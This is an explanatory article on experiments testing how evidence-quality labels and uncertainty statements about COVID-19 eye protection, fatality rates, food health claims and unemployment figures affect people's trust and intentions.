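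The researchers chose eye protection over the infographic's other two measures, masks and distancing, because Americans were already arguing about those and might have had firm opinions. Participants in both experiments came from the same panel and earned points worth about a dollar. Before randomly assigning participants to groups and showing them an infographic, the researchers excluded those who said they had not been paying attention or taking the survey seriously. Because of this timing, the exclusions could not make the groups differ. The researchers also registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable comparisons afterwards.

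### The same percentages with "low" or "high" beside them

Experiment 1 compared the labels "low" and "high" among 949 people from 24 to 29 September 2020. Everyone saw the *Lancet*'s figures of 16.0% and 5.5%. The *Lancet* had rated the evidence "low", so the researchers made up the "high" rating. They also described the rating as "quality of evidence" for about half the participants and "certainty of evidence" for the rest, which gave four groups of 223 to 243 people.

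Participants looked at the infographic once and then answered the 7-point questions on separate pages. The three trust questions were about "the information you saw on the effectiveness of eye protection". The other two asked how effective eye protection was "for reducing the chance of infection or transmission of COVID-19", and how likely people were to wear it "when in busy public places".

| Experiment 1 | "Low" | "High" | Cohen's d |
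|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the figure | 4.11 | 4.74 | 0.39 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 4.16 | 4.64 | 0.27 |
| Intention to wear eye protection | 3.47 | 3.85 | 0.18 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and they get smaller from top to bottom. This is unsurprising because the label describes the information, so it bears most directly on whether people trust it. Whether they wear goggles in a supermarket also depends on comfort, cost and embarrassment. Even in the "high" group, the average intention to wear them was slightly below the middle of the scale.

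The middle row shows that participants took a GRADE rating of "low" to mean that eye protection worked less well, although the rating leaves open whether the true effect is larger or smaller than the estimate. That may be a sensible inference, since people who know that weak studies tend to overstate a treatment's effect should discount a large one. But someone who thought the label only widened the range of possible effects would have had no reason to rate eye protection as less effective.

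### "Quality" or "certainty"

Schneider and colleagues thought "quality" might sound more judgemental than "certainty", the word GRADE's developers now prefer. On average, the choice of word made no difference to any of the three outcomes. Trust in the figure averaged 4.43 with either word. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.21 to 0.21, so the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect on trust.

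However, the comparison averages over the "low" and "high" versions, so if "quality" made "low" sound worse and "high" sound better, the two effects would cancel out. Only a test for an interaction between the wording and the level would detect this, and the researchers treated interactions between their groups as exploratory.

Participants rated their understanding of "quality" as slightly easier and more complete than their understanding of "certainty" (5.68 against 5.47, d = 0.15). The researchers did not test what participants thought either word meant, and they advised against choosing between the two on this evidence.

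### Numeracy, trust and intentions

The researchers scored each participant's numeracy, or skill with numbers, on an 8-point scale. The gap between the "low" and "high" labels was wider among more numerate participants, both for trust in the figure and for perceived effectiveness. This is a little surprising, because the label was a word and only the percentages required arithmetic. Perhaps people who were comfortable with the percentages had more attention left for the label. More numerate people may also be more used to the idea that a precise figure can come from a bad study. Schneider and colleagues pointed to a possible parallel among experts, since panels that write clinical guidelines are more likely to make strong recommendations when the evidence is good.

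The numeracy result came from one of many secondary analyses, so it may be due to chance. The researchers tried to follow it up in Experiment 2 by making the percentages harder to grasp. The infographic showed each risk as a grid of small icons, with coloured icons for the people who became infected, but half of the participants saw only the numbers. If people who struggle with the numbers also neglect the label, removing the icons might have weakened the label's effect. But participants without the icons said they understood the information just as well as the others did (p = 0.97), so removing the icons had not made the percentages harder to grasp and could not test this idea. The label's effect also didn't depend on how well people answered questions about the numbers.

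Schneider and colleagues had also predicted how the label would reach people's intentions: "low" would reduce trust, and lower trust would make people less inclined to wear eye protection. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. In Experiment 1 the "low" label reduced intentions by 0.39 points, made up as follows:

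−0.39 = −0.48 (through trust) + 0.09 (any other route)

The 0.09 was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so in this analysis trust accounted for the whole effect. This is consistent with the predicted chain but can't establish it, because the researchers randomly assigned only the labels, not trust. Someone who already liked the idea of wearing goggles might rate the figure as trustworthy and plan to wear them, without either answer causing the other.

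### Taking the label away

Most published estimates have no quality label. Experiment 2, run from 14 to 16 October 2020 with 1,191 people, added a group who saw the infographic with no mention of evidence quality. The researchers dropped the word "certainty" and kept the infographic on screen above each question so nobody had to rely on memory. Of the participants, 402 saw a "low" label, 398 saw a "high" label and 391 saw no label.

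| Experiment 2 | "Low" | No label | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the figure | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear eye protection | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

The gap between "low" and "high" was almost the same as before for trust (d = 0.38) and slightly larger for perceived effectiveness (d = 0.32). This replication with new people within a month is good evidence that the effect is real, at least for this infographic. The new comparison with no label showed that "low" also reduced trust (d = 0.25, p = 0.001) and perceived effectiveness (d = 0.19, p = 0.018). The differences between "high" and no label were not significant.

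By chance, the "low" group had fewer graduates (about 40%) than the no-label group (47%) or the "high" group (46%). Even if graduates trusted the figure one point more than other people did, this imbalance would account for less than 0.1 of the 0.41-point gap in trust between the "low" and no-label groups.

Intentions did not differ significantly between the groups, but the result is compatible with Experiment 1. The "low" group was again less inclined to wear eye protection than the "high" group, by 0.23 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.53 that includes the 0.38 found in Experiment 1. Together, the two experiments give a gap of roughly 0.3 points on a 7-point scale, or a d of about 0.15. The label probably affects what people say they will do, but only slightly.

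### Whether no label works like "high"

Schneider and colleagues concluded that, without a label, participants responded to the information as if it were high quality. Their research group at Cambridge, the Winton Centre, goes further on its project page *Communicating Quality of Evidence*, writing that people without quality information "tend to assume a high quality level". Such an assumption is one possible reason for the participants' ratings.

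Even the claim about the ratings is stronger than the data justify. Chance could easily produce a non-significant difference, but that doesn't mean the true gap is zero. The "high" group trusted the figure 0.19 points more than the no-label group, and the interval for this gap runs from about 0 to 0.42. If the true gap were at the top of that range, adding a "high" label would change trust about as much as adding a "low" label.

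The experiment was also too small to settle whether people respond alike to no label and "high". The researchers based the sample size on Experiment 1, which compared "low" with "high", but the gap between no label and "high" was only a third as large. If the true gap is 0.2 points, an experiment of this size would find it significant only about one time in four, after correcting for three comparisons. To show that two groups respond alike, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and recruit enough people to rule out a gap that size.

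A simple way to place the no-label group is to ask how far along the path from "low" to "high" it sits. For trust in the figure this is

(4.48 − 4.07) / (4.68 − 4.07) = 0.67

and for perceived effectiveness it is 0.63. The no-label group was therefore about two thirds of the way from "low" to "high". It was closer to "high", as the researchers had cautiously predicted, but not at the same point. An average can also come from very different individuals. If two thirds of readers took the evidence to be good and the rest were as wary as people who saw "low", the result would look the same.

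It isn't certain that the group was closer to "high" at all. If "low" really pulls trust down by more than "high" pushes it up, then the difference between the two gaps

(4.48 − 4.07) − (4.68 − 4.48) = 0.21

should be reliably above zero. Using the spread implied by the published figures, the 95% interval for it is roughly −0.2 to 0.6. The no-label group could be exactly in the middle. One gap is significant and the other isn't, but that does not show that the two gaps differ. The case for a lopsided response therefore rests partly on later work. In three experiments with a COVID-19 fatality rate, which the next section describes, the same researchers found a broadly similar pattern.

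### A good default or a stronger reaction to bad news

Schneider and colleagues gave two possible reasons why a "low" label might affect people more than a "high" one. People may assume by default that evidence is fairly good when it is presented clearly, with neat percentages and no sign of doubt. They then learn little from a "high" label but more from a "low" one. Alternatively, people may start from a neutral view of the evidence and react more strongly to "low" than to "high". The researchers compared this with loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it.

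Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, link the default explanation to older psychological work suggesting that people automatically believe what they understand. On that view, readers of an unlabelled figure may make no assumption about the evidence because they never think about it.

If people assume that unlabelled evidence is good, they will trust an estimate from weak studies too much, and the label "low" corrects this. If they start neutral and overreact to "low", the label may make them trust the estimate too little, and a communicator might look for a milder way to express the same doubt.

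The experiments can't separate the two explanations, because both predict that "low" will have the larger effect. Researchers could try to separate them by asking people who had seen no label how good they thought the evidence was. Their answers should be close to those of people who saw "high" if the default explanation is right, and near the middle of the scale if the bad-news explanation is right. But the question itself may start people thinking about evidence quality for the first time.

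Another option would be to add a "moderate" label. If people assume that unlabelled evidence is high quality, "moderate" should reduce trust below the no-label level. If they assume it is of middling quality, the label should make little difference, unless the word "moderate" sounds mildly negative. Researchers could then compare ratings without asking the no-label group about evidence quality.

### What shoppers assume about an unlabelled health claim

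In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released a large experiment on a question very similar to the one Schneider and colleagues later studied. They believed theirs was the first published evidence on how people respond to ratings of the evidence behind health findings. The FDA regulates statements on food packages such as "calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis". In 1999 a court criticised it for not considering whether disclaimers could make less well supported claims acceptable, so it needed to know whether such disclaimers worked.

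Derby and Levy (2005), in *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts*, report interviews with 1,920 shoppers in five American malls. Each shopper looked at labels for two products, such as tuna with a claim about omega-3 fats and heart disease. Some saw the claim with no comment on the evidence, while others saw it with a school-style grade of B, C or D or a phrase such as "promising but not conclusive". The shoppers then rated how certain the scientific evidence for the claim was, a question the eye-protection experiments did not ask directly about unlabelled evidence.

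The phrases failed to communicate the intended order of strength. The grades did communicate it, but when Derby and Levy gave claims the grade that suited the evidence, shoppers usually rated the science as more certain than when the claim had no grade. The increase was significant for a B on tuna and for a C on eggs with a claim about selenium and cancer. Only a D, on spaghetti sauce, lowered the rating. Some participants instead read a one-page summary of the research. Even when the summary described major weaknesses, they rated the evidence no lower than shoppers who had seen only the claim.

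These shoppers evidently did not assume that an unlabelled claim had excellent evidence behind it. Derby and Levy suggested that a grade of B or C might sound better than what people already thought of health claims on packages in general.

A later experiment, the FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*, had more mixed results. It used real claims and added an A grade, and each grade followed the words "FDA says that the science behind this claim is". Participants rated the strength of the evidence from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). The table gives the difference between a claim's rating with a grade and its rating without one. The agency tested two claims with an A grade and two with a D.

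| Grade shown | Foods | Dietary supplements |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.48 and +0.09 | +0.59 and +1.05 |
| B | −0.23 | +0.52 |
| C | −1.22 | −1.13 |
| D | −2.22 and −2.58 | −1.62 and −1.02 |

For foods, people rated the evidence for ungraded claims about as highly as for claims graded A or B, which fits a default assumption of good evidence. For supplements, they rated ungraded claims between B and C, and a good grade raised the rating by half a point to a point. How far a label raises or lowers ratings seems to depend on what people expected before they saw it. This supports a version of the default explanation in which the default varies with the setting. For example, people may assume better evidence behind a medical infographic about a pandemic than behind the claims on a bottle of capsules.

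The comparison with the eye-protection experiments is loose. A grade from a government regulator is partly an endorsement, unlike a bare "low" or "high" on an infographic. Participants in the FDA study who saw a B on a food rated the evidence no higher than for an ungraded claim, but they thought the food was more likely to prevent the disease. The two FDA studies also had conflicting results for foods. A C raised perceived certainty for one food in the 2005 study but sharply lowered the rating in the later one. Shoppers in the 2005 study never saw an A, so they may have had less sense of how much higher a claim could be graded.

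### Limits of the eye-protection experiments

An error in preparing the images cropped a column of grey icons from the eye-protection grid, leaving 45 icons instead of 50. The grid therefore showed a risk of about 6.1%, while the printed figure was 5.5%. Schneider and colleagues read the participants' written comments and found nobody confused by it. The same error appeared under every label, so it is very unlikely to have caused the differences between labels. It might have affected the comparison between versions with and without icons, but that comparison showed no significant difference.

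No participant saw a "moderate" or "very low" label, a reason for the rating, or a symbol such as the padlocks that the Education Endowment Foundation uses. The infographic also gave no range around 5.5%, so the experiments can't show how readers combine a margin of error with a quality label.

Neither experiment varied who was providing the information. People who distrust a health agency may already doubt its unlabelled figures, so a "low" label might reduce their trust less. In their fatality-rate studies, Schneider and colleagues gave no source for the figure so that attitudes to a particular organisation would not affect the answers. That makes the effect of the label clearer, but in practice people usually know where a figure comes from.

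Both experiments took place in one country and concerned a single precaution, and nobody checked whether participants did what they said they would.

Later trials suggest that the result may not extend to other ways of describing weak evidence. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports two web experiments, in the United States and Norway, about a randomised trial of wearing glasses against COVID-19. Some participants read a description of the uncertainty, in plain language or in GRADE's standard wording, and others read none. The descriptions had no detectable effect on how beneficial people thought glasses were, or on how likely they were to wear them if cases were rare. Ratings of the information also differed little, with a few exceptions. Readers may overlook a hedged sentence more easily than the single word "low".

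## Evidence of unknown quality and reasons for a rating: the fatality-rate experiments

The eye-protection experiments left out a common situation, in which the publisher of a number doesn't know how good the evidence is. In the spring of 2020 this was true of the COVID-19 fatality rate, the share of people with the disease who died, which was one of the most closely watched numbers of the pandemic. Schneider and colleagues showed that number to British adults in three experiments, a few months before their eye-protection work, and published the results in 2022. They told some participants that the quality of the evidence was good, some that it was poor, and some that it was unknown.

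### The figure and the questions

Participants in the first study read that of every 100 people in the UK who tested positive for COVID-19, an estimated 8 would die. This figure, the case fatality rate, depends heavily on who gets tested. If 8 of 100 known patients die but testing has missed another 300 people with mild infections, the death rate among everyone infected is 2 in 100. Doctors were also unsure which deaths the virus had caused. The researchers took the current figure from an Oxford University website before each study. It was 8 in April, 15 in May and 14 in July.

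The studies ran on 9–11 April, 7–11 May and 6–9 July, and the analyses covered 1,942, 2,155 and 2,392 people. Two online panels each supplied half of every sample, with quotas for age and gender. The supplement lists 83% to 85% of participants as having at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent. That is far above the national share, so either the samples were unusually well educated or the category was broader than its label suggests.

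The researchers asked people to pick the fatality rate they had just seen from four options and excluded those who couldn't, which removed 7% to 10% of responses. These exclusions came after people had read their label, unlike those in the eye-protection experiments, so they could have made the groups differ. They were few enough that this probably matters little.

The researchers measured trust in the figure the same way they later did for eye protection. For decision use, they averaged two 7-point ratings, one of how likely people were to base their own COVID-19 decisions on the rate and one of how far they thought the government should base its handling of the pandemic on it.

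### April: low quality against no label

A third of the participants in the first study saw only the rate. The others also read that the quality of the evidence was "uncertain, because there is disagreement between experts" or "uncertain, because there is a lack of data".

Trust in the figure averaged 4.40 without a label, 4.08 when experts disagreed (Cohen's d = 0.24) and 4.00 when data were lacking (d = 0.28). Use of the figure in decisions fell from 5.06 to 4.77 (d = 0.20) and 4.79 (d = 0.19), respectively. All four drops were statistically significant.

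Schneider and colleagues call both statements "low quality" conditions, although neither contained the word "low". They argued that the reasons implied low quality. To test this in July, they gave two groups the same reason, expert disagreement, but described the quality of the evidence as "uncertain" to one group and "low" to the other. The groups did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.099) or decision use (p = 0.53). However, the published test statistic implies a gap in trust of roughly 0.2 points, which is not negligible compared with a labelling effect of 0.3 or 0.4. The two words probably have similar effects, but the test was too small to show that they are interchangeable.

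### May: high and unknown quality against no label

The second study added favorable ratings of the evidence. Two groups read that its quality was "fairly certain", one because experts largely agreed and the other because there was a large amount of data. The researchers thought that "certain" alone would mislead people, given how little anyone knew. Another group got the unknown-quality label and read that the quality was uncertain and "could be high or could be low."

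| May | Trust in the figure | Decision use |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 4.20 | 5.01 |
| Unknown quality | 3.65 | 4.50 |
| "Fairly certain", experts agree | 4.56 | 5.06 |
| "Fairly certain", plenty of data | 4.41 | 5.00 |

The unknown-quality label reduced trust by about half a point compared with no label (d = 0.36) and reduced decision use by almost as much (d = 0.33). Saying that experts agreed raised trust (d = 0.24), the only time in the three studies that a favourable statement did significantly better than no statement. Saying that there was plenty of data raised trust by less, and that increase could be due to chance. Neither favourable statement changed decision use.

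People who saw the unknown-quality label were also less inclined to share the rate with a friend and less keen for the government to publish it. The researchers dropped both questions after May because the answers were hard to interpret. Someone might share a doubtful figure as a warning, or want the government to publish it for openness.

Decision use also differs from behaviour, since a participant could think the rate a poor guide for policy and still wash their hands. In April and May, Schneider and colleagues asked whether the information had made people more or less likely to stay at home, keep their distance and follow other health advice. Most said it had made no difference, and the labels had no significant effect on the answers.

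### July: all the labels together

The April and May studies can't be compared directly, because the rate, the news and the participants had changed. Even among people shown no label, average trust fell from 4.40 in April to 4.20 in May and 3.93 in July. The third study therefore tested every kind of label in one experiment, with about 300 people in each group. It used the plain words "low" and "high", with and without a reason. The evidence on the fatality rate was so mixed that the researchers felt they could defend any of the labels. They explained the actual state of the evidence to all participants afterwards.

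| July | Trust in the figure | d against no label | Decision use | d against no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.93 | | 4.52 | |
| Low | 3.47 | 0.31* | 4.09 | 0.28* |
| Low, experts disagree | 3.60 | 0.23 | 4.29 | 0.16 |
| Low, lack of data | 3.59 | 0.23 | 4.20 | 0.21 |
| Unknown quality | 3.60 | 0.22 | 4.07 | 0.29* |
| High | 4.16 | 0.16 | 4.53 | 0.00 |
| High, experts agree | 4.21 | 0.18 | 4.57 | 0.03 |

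*Significant after correction for 21 comparisons.

Of the three low labels, only the one without a reason differed significantly from no label. The unknown-quality label significantly reduced decision use, but its reduction in trust was not significant (p = 0.09). A large part of the reason for these near misses is that the researchers corrected for comparing seven groups in 21 pairs. The correction requires stronger evidence for each pair, to limit the risk of a false finding among them. In a simple comparison of two groups of 300, the gap in trust between the unknown-quality label and no label would have had a p-value of about 0.006. An effect of nearly the same size was clearly significant in April, when the groups were twice as large and there were only three pairs. The July results therefore don't show that the labels with reasons had no effect.

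Schneider and colleagues summarise the effects of low- and unknown-quality labels as d = 0.19 to 0.36 compared with no label, and the effects of high-quality labels as d = 0.24 to 0.50 compared with low- or unknown-quality ones. Some results fall outside these ranges. In May, the gap in trust between the expert-agreement and unknown-quality labels was 0.62, and some non-significant gaps in July were as small as 0.16. Most of the effects are small by the usual convention, and a few are medium.

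The July results also bear on whether people treat an unlabelled figure as if its evidence were good. For trust, the no-label group was again two thirds of the way from "low" to "high", as it was in the second eye-protection experiment:

(3.93 − 3.47) / (4.16 − 3.47) = 0.67

For decision use it was almost all the way:

(4.52 − 4.09) / (4.53 − 4.09) = 0.98

Across May and July, four favourable labels changed average decision use by at most 0.05 points. So the case that people treat unlabelled evidence as good is stronger for their stated use of a figure than for their trust in it. The labels may have had little effect partly because good evidence isn't enough to make a national death rate useful for personal decisions. If so, no favourable label could have raised the score much.

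### Why "could be high or could be low" works like "low"

Taken literally, the unknown-quality label gives readers almost no information, since people who saw no label didn't know the quality of the evidence either. Yet in July, trust was only 0.13 points higher with this label than with the "low" label, and decision use was 0.02 points lower. Neither difference was significant, but the gap in trust could still be as large as a third of a point, so the two labels may not have quite the same effect.

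Someone who thought high and low quality equally likely might give ratings halfway between those for the two labels, at about 3.82 for trust and 4.31 for decision use. The actual averages were lower, at 3.60 and 4.07. By a rough calculation, both differences are just larger than chance would usually produce, so people seem to have leaned towards assuming the quality was low.

Schneider and colleagues had predicted this from research on ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds that Ellsberg's urns made famous. An ambiguity-averse person who hears that the evidence may be poor gives that possibility extra weight. This explains the results for decision use better than those for trust, because Ellsberg's subjects were choosing bets, whereas the trust questions asked about a belief, whether a figure was accurate. Ambiguity aversion also doesn't fully explain why giving no quality label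 did less damage, since the quality of unlabelled evidence is just as unknown. Perhaps people mind missing information only when something makes them notice it is missing.

The researchers also suggest that readers may infer something from the fact that quality is mentioned at all. If readers assume that only reliable figures get published, an unexpected remark that the evidence might be poor gives them a reason for doubt. Similarly, a friend who recommends a restaurant but adds "the food could be good or bad" makes you doubt the recommendation. On this view, it was reasonable for readers to lower their trust, because people who volunteer such a remark usually have a reason. But mentioning quality can't by itself explain the drop, since describing the quality as "high" did not reduce trust.

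A third possible explanation is the wording. The unknown-quality label began by calling the quality of the evidence "uncertain", which had much the same effect as "low" in the other conditions. Some readers may have taken the first sentence as a judgement on the evidence and paid little attention to the second. People also found the May information harder to understand with this label than with no label or a favourable one, although most still found it easy. They weren't asked separately about the rate and the statement about its evidence.

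An experiment could test whether the unknown-quality label has its effect because people are averse to ambiguity or because they infer that something is wrong. Participants would first read a dozen estimates that all carried ratings, some of them "not yet assessed", so that the label seemed routine. Its effect should then shrink if inference explains it and persist if ambiguity aversion does. Schneider and colleagues also expect the setting to matter when no rating is given. Where ratings are normal, readers might take a missing one as a warning.

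A change of emphasis can create doubt even where the evidence is strong. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans. Some read an older page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention saying that vaccines have no link with autism, and others read the 2025 version, which emphasised that a link could not be ruled out. Those who read the newer version rated vaccines as riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated. This supports the inference explanation less strongly than it appears to, because the new page changed the claim as well as the description of the evidence. Readers who became more worried may have believed the new claim.

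### Whether a reason helps

Reviewers and climate scientists often give reasons for their ratings, such as divided experts or thin data. None of the three studies found a significant difference between reasons. In April the two explanations for poor evidence differed by a d of 0.05 for trust and 0.01 for decision use. In May the two explanations for good evidence differed by 0.10 for trust and 0.04 for decision use. The July study also tested labels without any explanation, and found no significant difference between "low" or "high" with a reason and the same label alone.

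The July averages suggest that giving a reason for a "low" rating may slightly reduce its negative effect. Trust was about 0.13 points higher with either reason than with none, and decision use was 0.20 points higher when the reason was expert disagreement. Chance could easily explain differences of this size, but the study can't rule out a real effect of about a third of a point.

Schneider and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the lack of a difference. The word "low" may be so strong that the reasons after it have no further effect. Each reason was also only a clause long, and showing two conflicting expert estimates might have conveyed disagreement more vividly. Finally, the fatality rate may have been too abstract for people to care why the evidence was weak, whereas a patient choosing a treatment might care.

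A later experiment tested reasons in a more personal setting and still found no difference between them. In *Navigating doubt* (2026), 946 Dutch participants imagined having a severe headache that existing medicines didn't relieve. They read about a new medicine that would work, or one whose effect was uncertain because the evidence was limited, because experts disagreed or because it depended on conditions. All three reasons for doubt made the medicine seem less effective and reduced people's intention to take it by similar amounts. Participants' health literacy, science literacy and dislike of uncertainty made no difference either.

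The comparison group in this experiment read a confident promise that the medicine would work, which is quite different from reading no label. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, found that control groups vary across the field, with some reading a statement of certainty and others reading no mention of uncertainty. A promise may account for part of any effect measured against it. The comparison between reasons doesn't have this problem.

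Other studies suggest that explanations can matter. Duke found that telling people the source of an analyst's uncertainty brought their approval of military operations closer to the stated confidence level. Southwell, Sheff and colleagues (2026), in *Acknowledging Uncertainty and the Scientific Process Increases Perceived Trustworthiness and Understanding*, used messages about an invented outbreak of foodborne illness. Some messages admitted uncertainty and explained how the science worked, which is much more explanation than a clause beginning with "because" gives.

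The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. The reason for a low rating mostly helps people decide what to do about weak evidence. If data are lacking, it may be worth collecting more, and if experts disagree, it may be worth hearing their arguments. The officials at the National War College responded to differences of this kind when Friedman and Zeckhauser asked whether leaders should gather more information before acting. Schneider and colleagues asked only whether the figure was trustworthy and whether to base decisions on it. Two readers could give the same low ratings on those questions and still disagree about whether to wait for more tests.

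### From label to decision

The labels affected decision use less than they affected trust in most comparisons, which suggested to the researchers that one might lead to the other. They had also asked how certain or uncertain people thought the fatality rate was, and they proposed this chain:

quality label → perceived uncertainty → trust in the figure → decision use

They tested it with a longer version of the mediation analysis used in the eye-protection work. Each arrow becomes a slope estimated from the answers. The first, *a*, is how much the label changes perceived uncertainty. The second, *b*, is how much trust changes with each point of perceived uncertainty, and the third, *c*, is how much decision use changes with each point of trust. The effect that passes along the whole chain is

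*a* × *b* × *c*

For a "low" label, *a* is positive, *b* is negative and *c* is positive, so the product is negative. In July the estimated product for "low" without a reason was −0.35, with an interval from −0.50 to −0.21, against a total drop in decision use of 0.43. The two figures come from slightly different calculations, so they give only an approximate share of the total drop. The researchers tested 16 pairs of groups across the three studies, and the interval excluded zero for all of them.

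This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers randomly assigned only the labels, as in the eye-protection experiments. The second and third slopes therefore show only which answers are correlated.

An invented case shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a "low" label reduces trust by 0.5 points and, by an entirely separate route, reduces decision use by 0.3. Suppose also that trust has no effect on decision use, but that people who generally respect official statistics score higher on both. As a result, someone one point higher on trust is on average 0.6 points higher on decision use. A simple mediation analysis multiplies the drop in trust by this slope:

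−0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3

It would attribute the whole effect to trust, although none of it passed through trust. Adding perceived uncertainty to the chain doesn't solve the problem, because the same general attitude could also affect how uncertain people feel.

Asking whether a figure is certain is very close to asking whether it is accurate and reliable, so the questions about the first two links may partly measure the same opinion. Schneider and colleagues cite the order of the July questions, which matched the order of the chain, as support for it. But people may form their opinions in a different order from the one in which they answer, and someone who has just called a figure uncertain may feel obliged to call it unreliable.

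The researchers compared their chain with two alternatives. A model that put trust before perceived uncertainty fitted clearly worse in every comparison. A model in which trust and uncertainty affect decisions side by side was much harder to reject. Two standard scores, AIC and BIC, weigh a model's fit against its complexity, and BIC penalises complexity more heavily in samples of this size. In July, AIC favoured the side-by-side model in 10 of 11 comparisons, while BIC favoured the chain in 10 of 11, so the preferred model depended on how heavily the score penalised complexity.

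In the side-by-side model, the path through trust was significant in all 16 comparisons, while the path through perceived uncertainty was significant in only four and its direction was inconsistent. With trust held constant, the greater uncertainty caused by the unknown-quality label went with slightly more decision use in May and slightly less in July. Trust therefore seems the better candidate for an intermediate step, and the evidence for a separate role of perceived uncertainty looks weak.

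Schneider and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They registered simpler analyses in advance and built the full chain during peer review, so they call it exploratory and avoid strong claims about cause. A firmer test would change trust by some means other than the label, for example by telling a random half of participants that a second team had repeated the calculation and got the same rate. If decision use rose along with trust, the link from trust to decision use would be more believable. But news of the repetition would probably also make the rate seem more certain, and it might affect decisions other than through trust.

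## Trust in the figure and trust in its source

In the fatality-rate experiments, Schneider and colleagues asked people whether the figure was accurate, reliable and trustworthy. Psychologists usually use a separate question to measure people's opinion of whoever published a figure, for example by asking how trustworthy the people responsible for it seem.

People can trust a figure and its source to different degrees. If a weather forecaster tells you it is too early to say whether Saturday will be dry, you can't plan a picnic around the forecast, but you may trust the forecaster more for admitting it. A researcher who asked one general question about trust couldn't tell whether people had lost faith in the forecast or in the forecaster. Someone can doubt one unemployment figure and still believe the next, but doubting the statistics office gives them a reason to doubt everything it publishes.

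### When trust should fall

A loss of trust is a problem only if the figure or its source deserved that trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, distinguish the communicator's trustworthiness from the receiver's trust, which should ideally match it.

Suppose a news story reports that British unemployment fell by 116,000, and a reader takes this for an exact count. If the reader then learns that the official range ran from 17,000 to 215,000, they should trust the figure less, because their earlier trust came from a misunderstanding. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) make this argument about their own results in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, calling such a reaction "not entirely inappropriate".

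The same reasoning applies to weak evidence. The "low" label reduced trust in the eye-protection figure, and the Norwegian glasses trial later gave the public good reason to be cautious about it.

Readers have less reason to think worse of the statisticians, who did the same work whether or not a newspaper printed the range. Disclosing the range is a sign of honesty. But readers may also wonder why the office couldn't be more precise, which is a fair question if a badly designed survey is the cause.

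People can therefore come to trust a source more in one respect and less in another. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, which reports randomised trials, notes that admitting uncertainty may make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. It cites a study in which 66% of participants thought a source more honest for discussing the uncertainty in its numbers. It may also matter who raises the uncertainty. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes an experiment with cancer news in which readers trusted scientists and journalists more when the scientists disclosed the uncertainty in their own work than when other experts raised it. Readers' ratings of both groups' expertise did not change.

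### Ranges and vague warnings

The 2020 paper reports five British experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read either a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. All then rated the number and the writers of the report on a scale from 1 to 7.

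| Experiment 1 | Estimate only | With a range | With a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The vague sentence reduced trust in the figure by one point (Cohen's d = 0.75) and trust in the source by about a third of a point (d = 0.28). The range had no significant effect on either.

In the next three experiments, the vague sentence again lowered trust in the figure, but no form of uncertainty significantly lowered trust in the source. In one of them, a sample of 1,050 people, matched to the UK population on age, gender and region, read an invented news article about net migration from the EU, a subject on which the public was divided. The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure from 3.90 to 3.28 (d = 0.42), while trust in the civil servants responsible for the statistics hardly changed. People who favoured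 immigration trusted both the number and the civil servants more than opponents did, but the two groups responded to uncertainty in the same way.

Small differences in format sometimes mattered. In the third experiment, "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" lowered trust in the figure by only 0.10 points, whereas "116,000 (±99,000)", which gives the same range, lowered it by about half a point. The difference may have been due to chance, because the plus-or-minus format had no significant effect in the migration experiment. Adding the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but it also didn't make people see the number as more uncertain.

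*Paper summary the effects of communicating uncertainty*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, concludes that people given ranges respond as they should, by becoming less confident in the number while still trusting the source. The second experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, and changed the vague wording to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. The doubled range should have made the figure seem much more uncertain, but the size of the uncertainty had no significant effect on how uncertain the figure seemed. The smallest uncertainty led to slightly more trust than the original one, but the largest did not lead to less. Readers mostly noticed only that there was some uncertainty, perhaps because they did not know what a normal margin for unemployment would be.

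The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of a story about an unexpected rise in unemployment from 3.8% to 3.9%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" found the figure slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19), but their trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did not change significantly. This is reassuring for editors. However, the range included the earlier 3.8%, so unemployment might not have risen at all, and few readers seem to have drawn that conclusion. The sample was also self-selected and already thought well of the statisticians, whose trustworthiness it rated 5.28 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.61 for the journalist.

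### The same test in 12 countries

Between March and May 2020, Kerr and colleagues ran a similar experiment in surveys of 10,519 people in 12 countries, including China, Mexico, Japan and Sweden. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. A third also saw "range between 10% and 34%", and another third also read that there was some uncertainty and that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower.

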